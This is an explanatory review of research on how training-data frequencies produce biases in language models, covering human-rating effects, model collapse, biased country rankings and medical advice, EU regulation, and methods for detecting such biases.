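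*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports instead that pretrained models almost never follow such cues. The format may explain the disagreement, since Gupta and colleagues found that most pretrained models do follow cues in plain text.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of its training. They asked it to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, rather than take tests from psychology, and counted how often it repeated an answer. They called a repeated answer deep if the model also gave it in other settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not.

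Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training, while the share affected by shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. When asked to name a butterfly, the model usually gave "monarch" from the start. But when asked for a random number, the pretrained model always gave 1, and after instruction tuning it gave 42 in 73% of cases. The instruction data contained a request for a random number with the answer 42, but most biases had no such obvious source.

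### Why human ratings favour familiar text

After instruction tuning, developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this stage exaggerates whatever was frequent in pretraining, because people like text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias. They write the rating *r* of a response *y* as its real usefulness plus a bonus for being typical, where typical means probable according to the pretrained model:

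$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(y)$$

Training seeks high ratings but penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best solution multiplies each pretrained probability by exp(r/β). The bonus therefore contributes a factor of p to the power α/β, which combines with the p that was already there:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{pretrained}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

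If raters reward familiarity at all, α is positive and the power is above one. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. When α equals β, the power is two. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives 69% and 31%. With a power of five, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. This sharpening can make even sampled output less varied.

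The same sharpening could strengthen a weak judgement bias. If a pretrained model chooses the biased option 55% of the time in the treatment and 45% in the control, its score is 0.10. Squaring the probabilities of the options and rescaling them to sum to one changes these rates to about 60% and 40%, which doubles the score. Sharpening cannot be the only reason that fine-tuned models score higher, because T5 and Mistral became more biased after instruction tuning alone.

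Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in real ratings of 6,874 pairs of responses, where raters had judged both responses to the same prompt equally correct. They used two large pretrained models to measure how typical each response was. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised a response's odds of being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the model.

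This is good evidence that ratings and typicality are correlated, but the more typical of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organised. In that case, the raters are rewarding a real merit. The estimate of α also does not give the power for an actual system, because it uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

Pretraining can also influence this stage through the reward model, which is usually a pretrained language model that developers train further on human ratings so that it can score responses automatically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama, which initially favoured words about agency, with ones built on Gemma, which favoured words about community. Training on the same kind of preference data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

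However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some fine-tuned models produce more varied output than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time, because one joke is the most probable response. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes and their probabilities. The most probable response to that request is a varied list, which the researchers expect to resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining text.

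Diversity here means how much the responses differed in meaning, scored out of 100 and averaged over a range of models from 2024 and 2025.

| | One response at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with the ordinary prompt, and another model's quality scores fell by only 1 to 3 points out of 100. But asking only for a list produced about 60% of the gain for stories and almost 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage in adding the probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding them lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised Llama 8B's from 92.4% to 93.8%.

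### Newer models do not always err like people

Most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments are old or small. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on six biases from the collection of business scenarios used in the dataset-swapping study. Only anchoring appeared in its human form, and it did so in all seven models, moving their answers by an average of 16% of the scale. Framing moved their answers by 34% of the scale in the opposite direction from people's, so a model that lacks the human bias can still be sensitive to wording that should not matter.

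Every model also showed the reverse of loss aversion, but this may not be an error, because always choosing the option with the highest average payoff would produce the same pattern. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutral, but the study did not test this.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases. That result mostly covers short reasoning, because GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average whatever limit Kraishan set. Kraishan also tested only five scenarios for each bias, so the choice of scenarios could explain the reversals in biases other than framing.

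*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. Those tests are famous, so a model may have learned the right answers from the many texts that explain them. Anchoring persists in Kraishan's less familiar scenarios, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that newer models have lost these biases.

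*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues instead that models exaggerate human biases, and do so more with each generation. Both trends could be real, since this commentary covers social as well as cognitive biases. Kraishan's results also differ from those of the researchers who built the scenarios, who found mostly human-like biases in 20 earlier models. But Kraishan used far fewer scenarios and averaged ten answers to each prompt, which may partly explain the difference.

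## Harms traced to over-represented answers, places and groups

Researchers cannot blame a harm on over-represented data unless they know what the data contained, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish their training text. Most studies of harm therefore measure lopsided answers carefully and infer the cause. The evidence is stronger where researchers controlled the training data, as in experiments that trained models on other models' output.

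### How chatbots rank places

Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), audited ChatGPT by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" between March and May 2025. The model had to answer with only one of the two names. The 311 comparisons, on topics including safety, bread and where people smell worse, covered 197 countries as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the places. A place gained a point if it won both times and lost one if it lost both times, so a country's score could run from −196 to 196.

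The model ranked rich countries at the top and most of Africa at the bottom when asked where people are smarter, with Chad last. It rated people in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or wealthy residents. Kerche and colleagues propose five overlapping biases to explain such rankings.

| Proposed bias | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
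| Availability | Relies on material that is plentiful and easy to collect, mostly in English | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low |
| Pattern | Repeats common word pairings | Finland and Singapore go with "smart" |
| Averaging | Reduces many sources to one prevailing impression | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Repeats familiar stereotypes | North Korea ranks as the stingiest country |
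| Proxy | Substitutes something countable for the quality in question | Start-up funding stands in for entrepreneurial spirit |

Most of these are claims about frequency, but Kerche and colleagues could not test them in their audit because they had no access to the training text. They describe their discussion as interpretive. The categories are also hard to prove wrong, because the same explanation can fit both a high rank and a low one. A shortage of text is supposed to explain why Western Sahara ranks last for musicians, but also why Iran, with little Persian text in the data, ranks first for poetry.

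The method also makes small preferences look large. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.1. This raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power, so a model that would otherwise answer "Germany" 55% of the time and "Brazil" 45% would answer "Germany" 88% of the time. A country can therefore finish last because of a slight but consistent preference. The ranking's extremes are a poor guide to how strongly the model associates Chad with stupidity, though the ranking can still be harmful.

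The University of Oxford's headline, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, overstates the evidence. Amplification would mean that ChatGPT's answers are more lopsided than its training data, and nobody compared the two.

The people at risk live in poor or thinly documented places, although the audit measured rankings, not lost visitors, jobs or investment. Kerche and colleagues also cite a more direct harm found by WorldBench, a 2024 project in which language models gave less accurate facts about countries with weaker economies, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

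Developers seem to have suppressed some of the most offensive rankings. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on questions about ugliness, stupidity or similar traits. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid insulting individuals but did not stop it from judging whole societies.

### Advice that favours existing arrangements

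Chatbots also tend to recommend what is already in place. Seth Wynes and collaborators at the University of Waterloo put about 7,500 climate-related questions to 11 language models, with at least six answering each question. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models supported a plan 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new.

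The effect is convincing because each policy was the existing one in some versions of the question. One version asked whether to introduce a policy that would cut emissions but harm a threatened species, and another asked whether to repeal such a policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the models preferred the existing policy whether it helped or hurt the climate, so they were not simply for or against climate action. It also reports that they were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing policy. That figure probably comes from a different calculation, since 70% is only about twice 34%, and the odds differ only by a factor of about 4.5.

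The cause is much less certain. People write about existing arrangements more often than proposed ones, which could make the existing arrangement the model's default answer. But a habit of saying "no" might produce a similar result, because "no" keeps the existing policy whether the question is about introducing a new one or repealing the old one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes language models that preferred inaction in moral dilemmas and leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same choice required a "yes". This habit could not explain a model that says "yes" to continuing a plan, which is how the university describes the 70%.

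Chance in training may also matter. In the dataset-swapping study by Itzhak and colleagues, a different random seed was enough to reverse one small model's status-quo bias.

Some preference for existing policies is also reasonable, because change has drawbacks and a policy that has lasted for years has at least proved workable. Wynes accepts that the bias may be harmless or even useful elsewhere, such as when it favors proven medical advice. But he considers it a problem for the climate because cutting emissions requires rapid change.

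The car recommendations offer a better clue about frequency. Models recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where they are common, but in almost every region they recommended them less often than people buy them. Bias amplification alone would not produce this pattern, because a model that exaggerated the local majority would recommend electric cars more often than people buy them in Norway, where most new cars are electric. The researchers suggest that the training text came from years when electric cars were rarer. This would be a case of prior shift, and it would explain the shortfall in both Norway and Canada. Flattery may also play a part, since models were four times as likely to recommend an electric car to someone who had already owned one.

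### A narrower range of claims

A chatbot that keeps returning to the most common claims can limit what people learn even if every claim is true. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this in 27 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked about 155 topics in 200 different ways each, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If *p* is a group's share of all the claims, the diversity is

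$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Diversity here means the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Ten claims that each appear 10% of the time have a diversity of 10. If one claim makes up 91% and the other nine make up 1% each, the diversity falls to about 1.65, although a reader could still find all ten.

The average model scored about 940 for variety when it answered from memory and 1,600 when it received relevant web pages. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more varied than its answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than the search results, but the correct figure is about 16%.

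Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, except in the Qwen family. This is evidence against knowledge collapse, in which models steadily narrow what people can find out, but it is not conclusive because people may be replacing searches with chatbots faster than chatbots are improving. The comparison also concerns what a whole population would see, whereas somebody who reads only the top search result encounters far fewer claims than 40 pages contain.

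Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, with estimated diversity scores of 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium and 724 for large. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Small models may instead score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that invents a different date each time would look more diverse.

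Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles more for any. The prompts were in English, so the result may not hold for prompts in Hindi or Portuguese. The amount of English text in the training data could explain the result, but the researchers did not measure it.

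Supplying web pages came closer to testing the effect of sources. The pages helped most for countries with the most varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and a set of general topics. The searches ran from the United States, which may be why American topics gained more than most.

### How rare cases disappear when models learn from models

As more text on the web comes from models, later models will learn from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain why this threatens rare cases first. Suppose a model reproduces its training data perfectly, and the next model learns only from a sample of *M* of its outputs. An item with probability *q* is missing from that sample with probability

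$$(1-q)^M$$

When each model in a chain learns only from a sample of the previous model's outputs, an item that makes up one in a thousand outputs has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. A missing item has a probability of zero in the next model, so it can never come back. An item that survives may become more or less common in the next sample, and over enough generations this random drift eliminates all but one item. An item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. If 95% of the original scans show no fracture, there is a 95% chance that the last model in the chain produces only scans without fractures.

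This differs from bias amplification because nothing systematically lowers the rare item's share. Averaged over many such chains, fractures would still make up 5% of the scans. Rare items disappear because their share starts closer to zero, and an item that reaches zero does not return.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, fine-tuning each generation on text from the one before. Later generations produced more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, but also errors that the original would never have made. A prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

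The model was very small, even for 2024. The researchers also generated its text with beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto found increases this kind of drift. The experiment shows that the process can happen in a language model, but it is weak evidence of how fast it happens in large ones.

Keeping real data changes the outcome because an item that disappears from the models' output can return through the real examples. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small.

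Much of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. If synthetic data raises a model's error by 20% and the error then stays level, the model has collapsed under a definition that covers any loss compared with training on real data alone, but not under one that requires the error to grow without limit. Accumulation does not always prevent even severe collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can do so for sufficiently well-behaved models but fails for some others.

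Schaeffer and colleagues consider the popular fear that future models will become useless unrealistic, since developers do not discard existing web data after each round of training. In the simple sampling model, the number of generations before only one item remains grows with the size of the data set, and they calculate that it would reach trillions for web-scale data. Rare facts are still at risk, because an item expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the data set is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare cases to be lost, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

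Counting how often a model produces a rare category may not reveal that typical examples of it are disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models on a mixture of fresh real pictures of clothing and the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, the rare category, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had deliberately disturbed some of the synthetic examples between rounds, which pushed some pictures of other items just over the boundary into the "bag" category and made real-looking bags less typical. The data sets were very small, so the 57% figure is weak evidence about commercial models.

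### Medicine

Models can cause medical harm without repeated training. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exaggerated differences in disease rates between groups when it wrote descriptions of example patients. Using real differences is consistent with Bayes' rule, but exaggerating them can cause missed diagnoses.

Suppose that 60% of people with a disease are women, and that a patient's symptoms alone indicate a 50% chance of having it. If the patient is a man, the odds should fall by a fifth (40% of patients are men, against 50% of the population), making the probability 44%. A model that behaves as if 95% of patients were women would divide the odds by ten, making the probability 9%.

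*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* examines whether models show such stereotypes when writing cases and whether they carry them into diagnosis. The researchers adapted Zack's prompts to 15 heart and circulatory conditions, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 15,000 cases each, and compared the patients' genders with US prevalence. They then took 50 real patients' notes, made a male and a female version of each, and had GPT-4o suggest diagnoses 100 times per version. Since only the gender changed, a consistent difference in the diagnoses must come from the model's response to gender. They concluded that the models reinforce an old bias against women.

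The evidence on race is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that Zack and colleagues found GPT-4 less likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients from underrepresented racial groups. It also reports that Ito and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups.

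None of these comparisons isolates the effect of frequency in the training data. When the patients a model describes don't match real prevalence, the model may be amplifying an imbalance in its training text, or it may be accurately reproducing textbooks and case reports that overuse the typical patient. The second explanation is reporting bias, which would make a model wrong about patients even if it matched its training text perfectly.

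Experiments with synthetic medical records give stronger evidence of a cause, because researchers control each model's training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) covers more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical notes, scans and reports on scans. With repeated training and no human checking, rare but critical findings vanished from the output, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill within hours. A growing share of the patients were middle-aged men. The models remained confident as they became less accurate, and doctors who did not know the documents' source judged them useless after two generations.

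These results describe what would happen if hospitals let unchecked output feed the next model, not what hospitals do now. Keeping only the synthetic records that resemble real ones, an obvious precaution, can speed up the loss of diversity. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* for organisations that cannot share raw data, as is common in healthcare. For example, a hospital that has never treated a certain rare disease would reject realistic records of it because they look unlike its own files. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by building a shared reference from several organisations' data without pooling the raw records.

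### The EU's duty to examine training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, violate fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The examination is especially important for systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the loop that removed the collapsed lungs. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and take into account the place where they will use it.

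High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. A general chatbot that ranks countries or recommends cars does not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would not cover most of the geographic and status-quo biases.

The duty does not yet apply. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the 2026 amendments postponed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they postponed it from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

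## Detecting biases that come from training frequencies

Anyone who can use a model can test it for lopsided answers, but connecting those answers to training frequencies also requires access to the training text. To show that the frequencies caused the bias, a tester has to change them and retrain the model.

### Accuracy by subgroup

The most basic test needs a set of cases with known answers, each labelled with its subgroup. The tester computes accuracy for each subgroup and looks at the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the Waterbirds dataset.

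Rare subgroups are often small in the test data too, which makes their scores unreliable. If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its accuracy is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 58% to 92%. With 1,600 right out of 2,000, the interval runs from 78% to 82%. Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller, since ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups. *meval* (2025) describes a statistical toolbox for testing subgroups that accounts for this by attaching an interval to every score and letting the user exclude groups below a minimum size.

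Picking out the lowest score can also produce false alarms. Suppose there are 20 groups of 20 cases each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. By chance alone, the worst group will score 65% or lower about 84% of the time. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) guards against this by comparing each subgroup with the remaining cases and applying a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold drops to 0.25%.

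A real gap can also arise because one group has a different mix of cases. If half of one group's fractures are hairline cracks, which are harder to detect, compared with a tenth of everyone's, a model will do worse on that group even if it treats every scan alike. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of cases, then compares their scores. In this example, each hairline crack in the population would count five times as much. If the gap then disappears, the mix of cases explains it.

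Worst-group accuracy usually covers only subgroups that someone defined in advance, as in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). Nobody would have defined subgroups by the faint colour difference that misled the cat-and-dog network.

### Removing the part that decides the answer

In a partial-input test, the tester withholds the part of the input that should determine the answer and measures how often the model is still right. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports such a test on six open models that answer questions about pictures. On the easiest questions, the models scored 40% to 69% with the picture and 5% to 9% without it, so the text alone revealed little about the answers.

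Many popular tests of image understanding include questions that models can answer without the images. According to *MMGist* (2026), models scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, without the diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, without the pictures. The wording of some questions reveals the answer, and models can answer others using facts learned in training.

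A model that scores low without the picture may still rely on learned associations when it has the picture. For example, it may need the picture to recognise a chicken, but then answer "two legs" without counting them. Altered pictures, such as the three-legged chicken, can reveal this bias.

A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can sometimes choose the right answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. In one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose a glass bottle, which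 was wrong.

But the models' written reasoning more often contained better strategies, such as ruling out false statements or working out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the ARC question, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. A model can therefore succeed on partial input through knowledge and inference as well as through a shortcut.

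A tester can also keep the structure of a question but replace its familiar words. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested whether models understand what sentence patterns mean, for example that "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that Emma is harder to help. They swapped the two people and used neutral names such as "Name B", so that a model could not succeed by favouring one name. Replacing words with made-up ones substantially lowered the models' scores. The models may have relied on familiar associations, but they may also handle unfamiliar strings poorly for other reasons.

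### Finding the default answer with an empty question

A content-free prompt keeps the instructions and answer options but replaces the question with a meaningless string, such as "N/A", or leaves it blank. The tester records the probability the model assigns to each answer and averages it over a few such prompts. Suppose a model averages 30% for "yes" and 70% for "no" on these prompts. If it then assigns 40% to "yes" on a real question, the question has made "yes" more likely, even though the model still answers "no".

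This estimate can be badly wrong. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models on question sets in which each answer was correct equally often. The models leaned towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction" when asked how two sentences were related.

Removing a model's default, as measured with empty questions, does not always improve its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on questions with four options. The four-option answers also became far more lopsided, so the empty questions had measured a preference that the model did not have on real ones. Averaging the model's scores over 100 real questions gave a safer estimate of the default; removing it never lowered this model's accuracy by more than 0.7 points. But this method requires suitable questions,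 with each answer right equally often.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several methods of this kind differ only in their reference point, which can be empty questions, random words from the same subject, or an average over real questions.

A default measured in one setting also rarely applies in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. This happened in 22% of transfers to another data set, and in only 10% of transfers to another prompt format or to another model in the same family. If the default depended mainly on how common "yes" and "no" are in the training text, it should carry over to a new prompt format much more often, so a content-free test can show that a model has a default answer without showing where that default comes from.

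### B-score

Some questions have several equally good answers, so accuracy cannot reveal a bias. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, compare how often a model gives an answer with and without sight of its earlier answers. They ask the same question in 30 separate conversations, then 30 times in a row in one conversation, shuffling any answer options each time. For an answer *a*,

$$B(a) = P_{\text{separate}}(a) - P_{\text{one conversation}}(a)$$

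When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time across separate conversations and about 10% of the time over repeated requests in a single conversation. The first row below uses those rates, and the other rows are invented.

| Question | Answer | Separate conversations | One conversation | B-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a random digit | 7 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 | +0.60 |
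| Pick a random digit | 3 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | −0.10 |
| Which digit is the only even prime? | 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| How many legs does this three-legged chicken have? | 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |

A positive score means that the model gives the answer less often once it can see its earlier answers. The tester does not need to know the right answer, but the score can't always distinguish a correct answer from a persistent error. Both score 0 in the last two rows. B-score works better for arbitrary choices than for the familiar wrong answers that models give about altered pictures.

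Vo and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on 36 questions. When the models had to choose at random among four options, the favourite's share fell from 77% to 29% once they could see their earlier answers, close to the ideal 25%. When the question asked for an opinion, it fell only from 89% to 68%. The researchers regard a choice that persists as a genuine preference, but a strongly learned association would persist too. The fall on random choices may also show only that a model avoids repeating itself, because a list of earlier answers makes it clear that variety is wanted.

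The researchers also used the score to decide which answers to accept, which improved those decisions by 9.3 points on their own questions. The practical benefit is uncertain because the paper gives the gain on standard tests as both 2.9 and 4.8 points, and because the researchers chose the cut-off values that maximised accuracy.

### Searching and counting the training text

If the training text is public, a tester can count how often a phrase occurs. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that does this for trillions of tokens. The engine treats every position in the text as the start of a passage running to the end, and stores these passages in alphabetical order. This puts all the passages that begin with a given phrase together, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough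 to find each one in a trillion tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index to trace a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in that data, keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words, and shows up to ten source documents for each. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one of its calculation steps in the fine-tuning data.

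Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Exact matching also misses text that says the same thing differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace traced longer pieces of code poorly when they had renamed variables, because every new name interrupts the match. Counts of facts have the same weakness. A search for "smoking causes lung cancer" misses "lung cancer due to smoking" and counts "nobody believed that smoking causes lung cancer" as support.

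### Testing words against labels

Labelled training data allows a more precise test. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the answer. For each word, they take the number of examples that contain it, *n*, and the share of those with a particular label, p̂. If p₀ is the share expected when the word carries no information, then

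$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In a sentence-inference set with three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word appears in 2,500 examples, 40% of which have the label "contradiction". The formula gives a *z* of 7.1. If the word appears in only 100 examples with the same 40%, *z* is 1.4, which could easily be chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so after a Bonferroni correction a word needs a *z* of roughly 5 to be statistically significant.

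The test found many more suspicious words than earlier methods, which looked for words that nearly always went with one label. The strongest included "for" and "to", which lean only slightly towards "neutral" but are very common. To check whether models had learned these associations, the researchers gave them single words as inputs. On average, the 50 words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 words least tied to it. In a data set about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. These were small models, and a single word is an unnatural input, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

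A high *z* means that a link between a word and a label is unlikely to be due to chance, but the link may still be weak. In a large enough data set, even a tiny imbalance will produce a high *z*. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the imbalance, as Gardner and colleagues show with a simple model of two equally common labels. If writers discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word goes with the less expected label, the share of the word's remaining examples that have the other label approaches 1/(2 − *r*) as they write more. When *r* is 0.2, this limit is about 56%.

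The standard is also debatable, because "amazing" really is more common in favourable film reviews, and a system that only has to sort reviews may reasonably use it. A word-by-word test also cannot detect cues that depend on sentence structure or combinations of words.

### Relating errors to frequency

With counts for many facts, a tester can check whether errors become more common as facts become rarer. The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits the odds of an error to the fact's frequency *f*:

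$$\log(\text{odds of an error}) = a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

If *b* is −0.7, a fact that is ten times as common has about half the odds of an error. Using the logarithm of frequency keeps a few extremely common facts from dominating the result. It also matches theory, since the prior enters a model's logits as a logarithm.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, ran a similar analysis on the colours of objects. For each object, they counted how often each of its two most common colours (such as green and purple for broccoli) appeared with it in text, and took the difference. They then checked whether four small models clearly preferred the more common colour when the prompt gave no other information. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference multiplied the odds of a clear preference by 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. For an object with even odds, that would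 raise the probability from 50% to between 85% and 90%.

Yet the difference in counts predicted individual cases poorly, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.62. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen object with the preference has a larger difference than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Hu and colleagues report similarly weak results, 0.53 to 0.66, for error detectors that work without outside evidence.

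The two results are compatible if the counts are very uneven. If the differences followed a bell curve, odds ratios this large would correspond to an AUC of at least 0.84. But Gong and colleagues used raw counts, not logarithms, so a few objects with enormous counts probably inflated the standard deviation. One standard deviation would then be much larger than the difference in counts between most pairs of objects. The large odds ratios are therefore good evidence of an association, but they do not mean that imbalance accounts for most of the models' preferences.

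The researchers also substituted counts from part of RedPajama, a public attempt to recreate the Llama models' training text, for the real ones. They used the same counts for a Qwen model. They call their analysis causal, but they observed the counts and did not change them.

Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily avoid the bias. Gong and colleagues studied Patchscopes, a method that has a language model describe its own internal activity. When that activity represented purple broccoli, the model could still describe the broccoli as green.

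### Why counts alone are not enough

Rare facts differ from common ones in other ways that affect accuracy, such as the difficulty of the questions about them. Suppose models answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, however frequent the fact. If 80% of the questions about common facts are easy, but only 20% of those about rare facts are, accuracy will be 82% on common facts and 58% on rare ones. This 24-point gap would look like an effect of frequency, even though it came entirely from difficulty. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty would remove the gap, if the tester can measure difficulty.

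Popularity also makes these biases harder to detect. Models tend to learn more about famous people, which probably explains why the models Hu and colleagues tested made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. A simple count of names would not separate this benefit from any harm caused by overused associations.

Wording also matters because common facts tend to be stated in common words, which may be easier for a model to process. A regression can include measures of difficulty, fame and wording alongside frequency, but it cannot correct for unmeasured causes.

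### Changing the counts and retraining

The strongest test for a frequency bias is to train the same model on two or more datasets that differ only in how often something appears, then compare the results. Difficulty, fame and wording are the same in every dataset, so they cannot explain a difference. The controlled overshadowing experiments, which varied the ratio of common to rare statements, are therefore better evidence than counts from a finished model.

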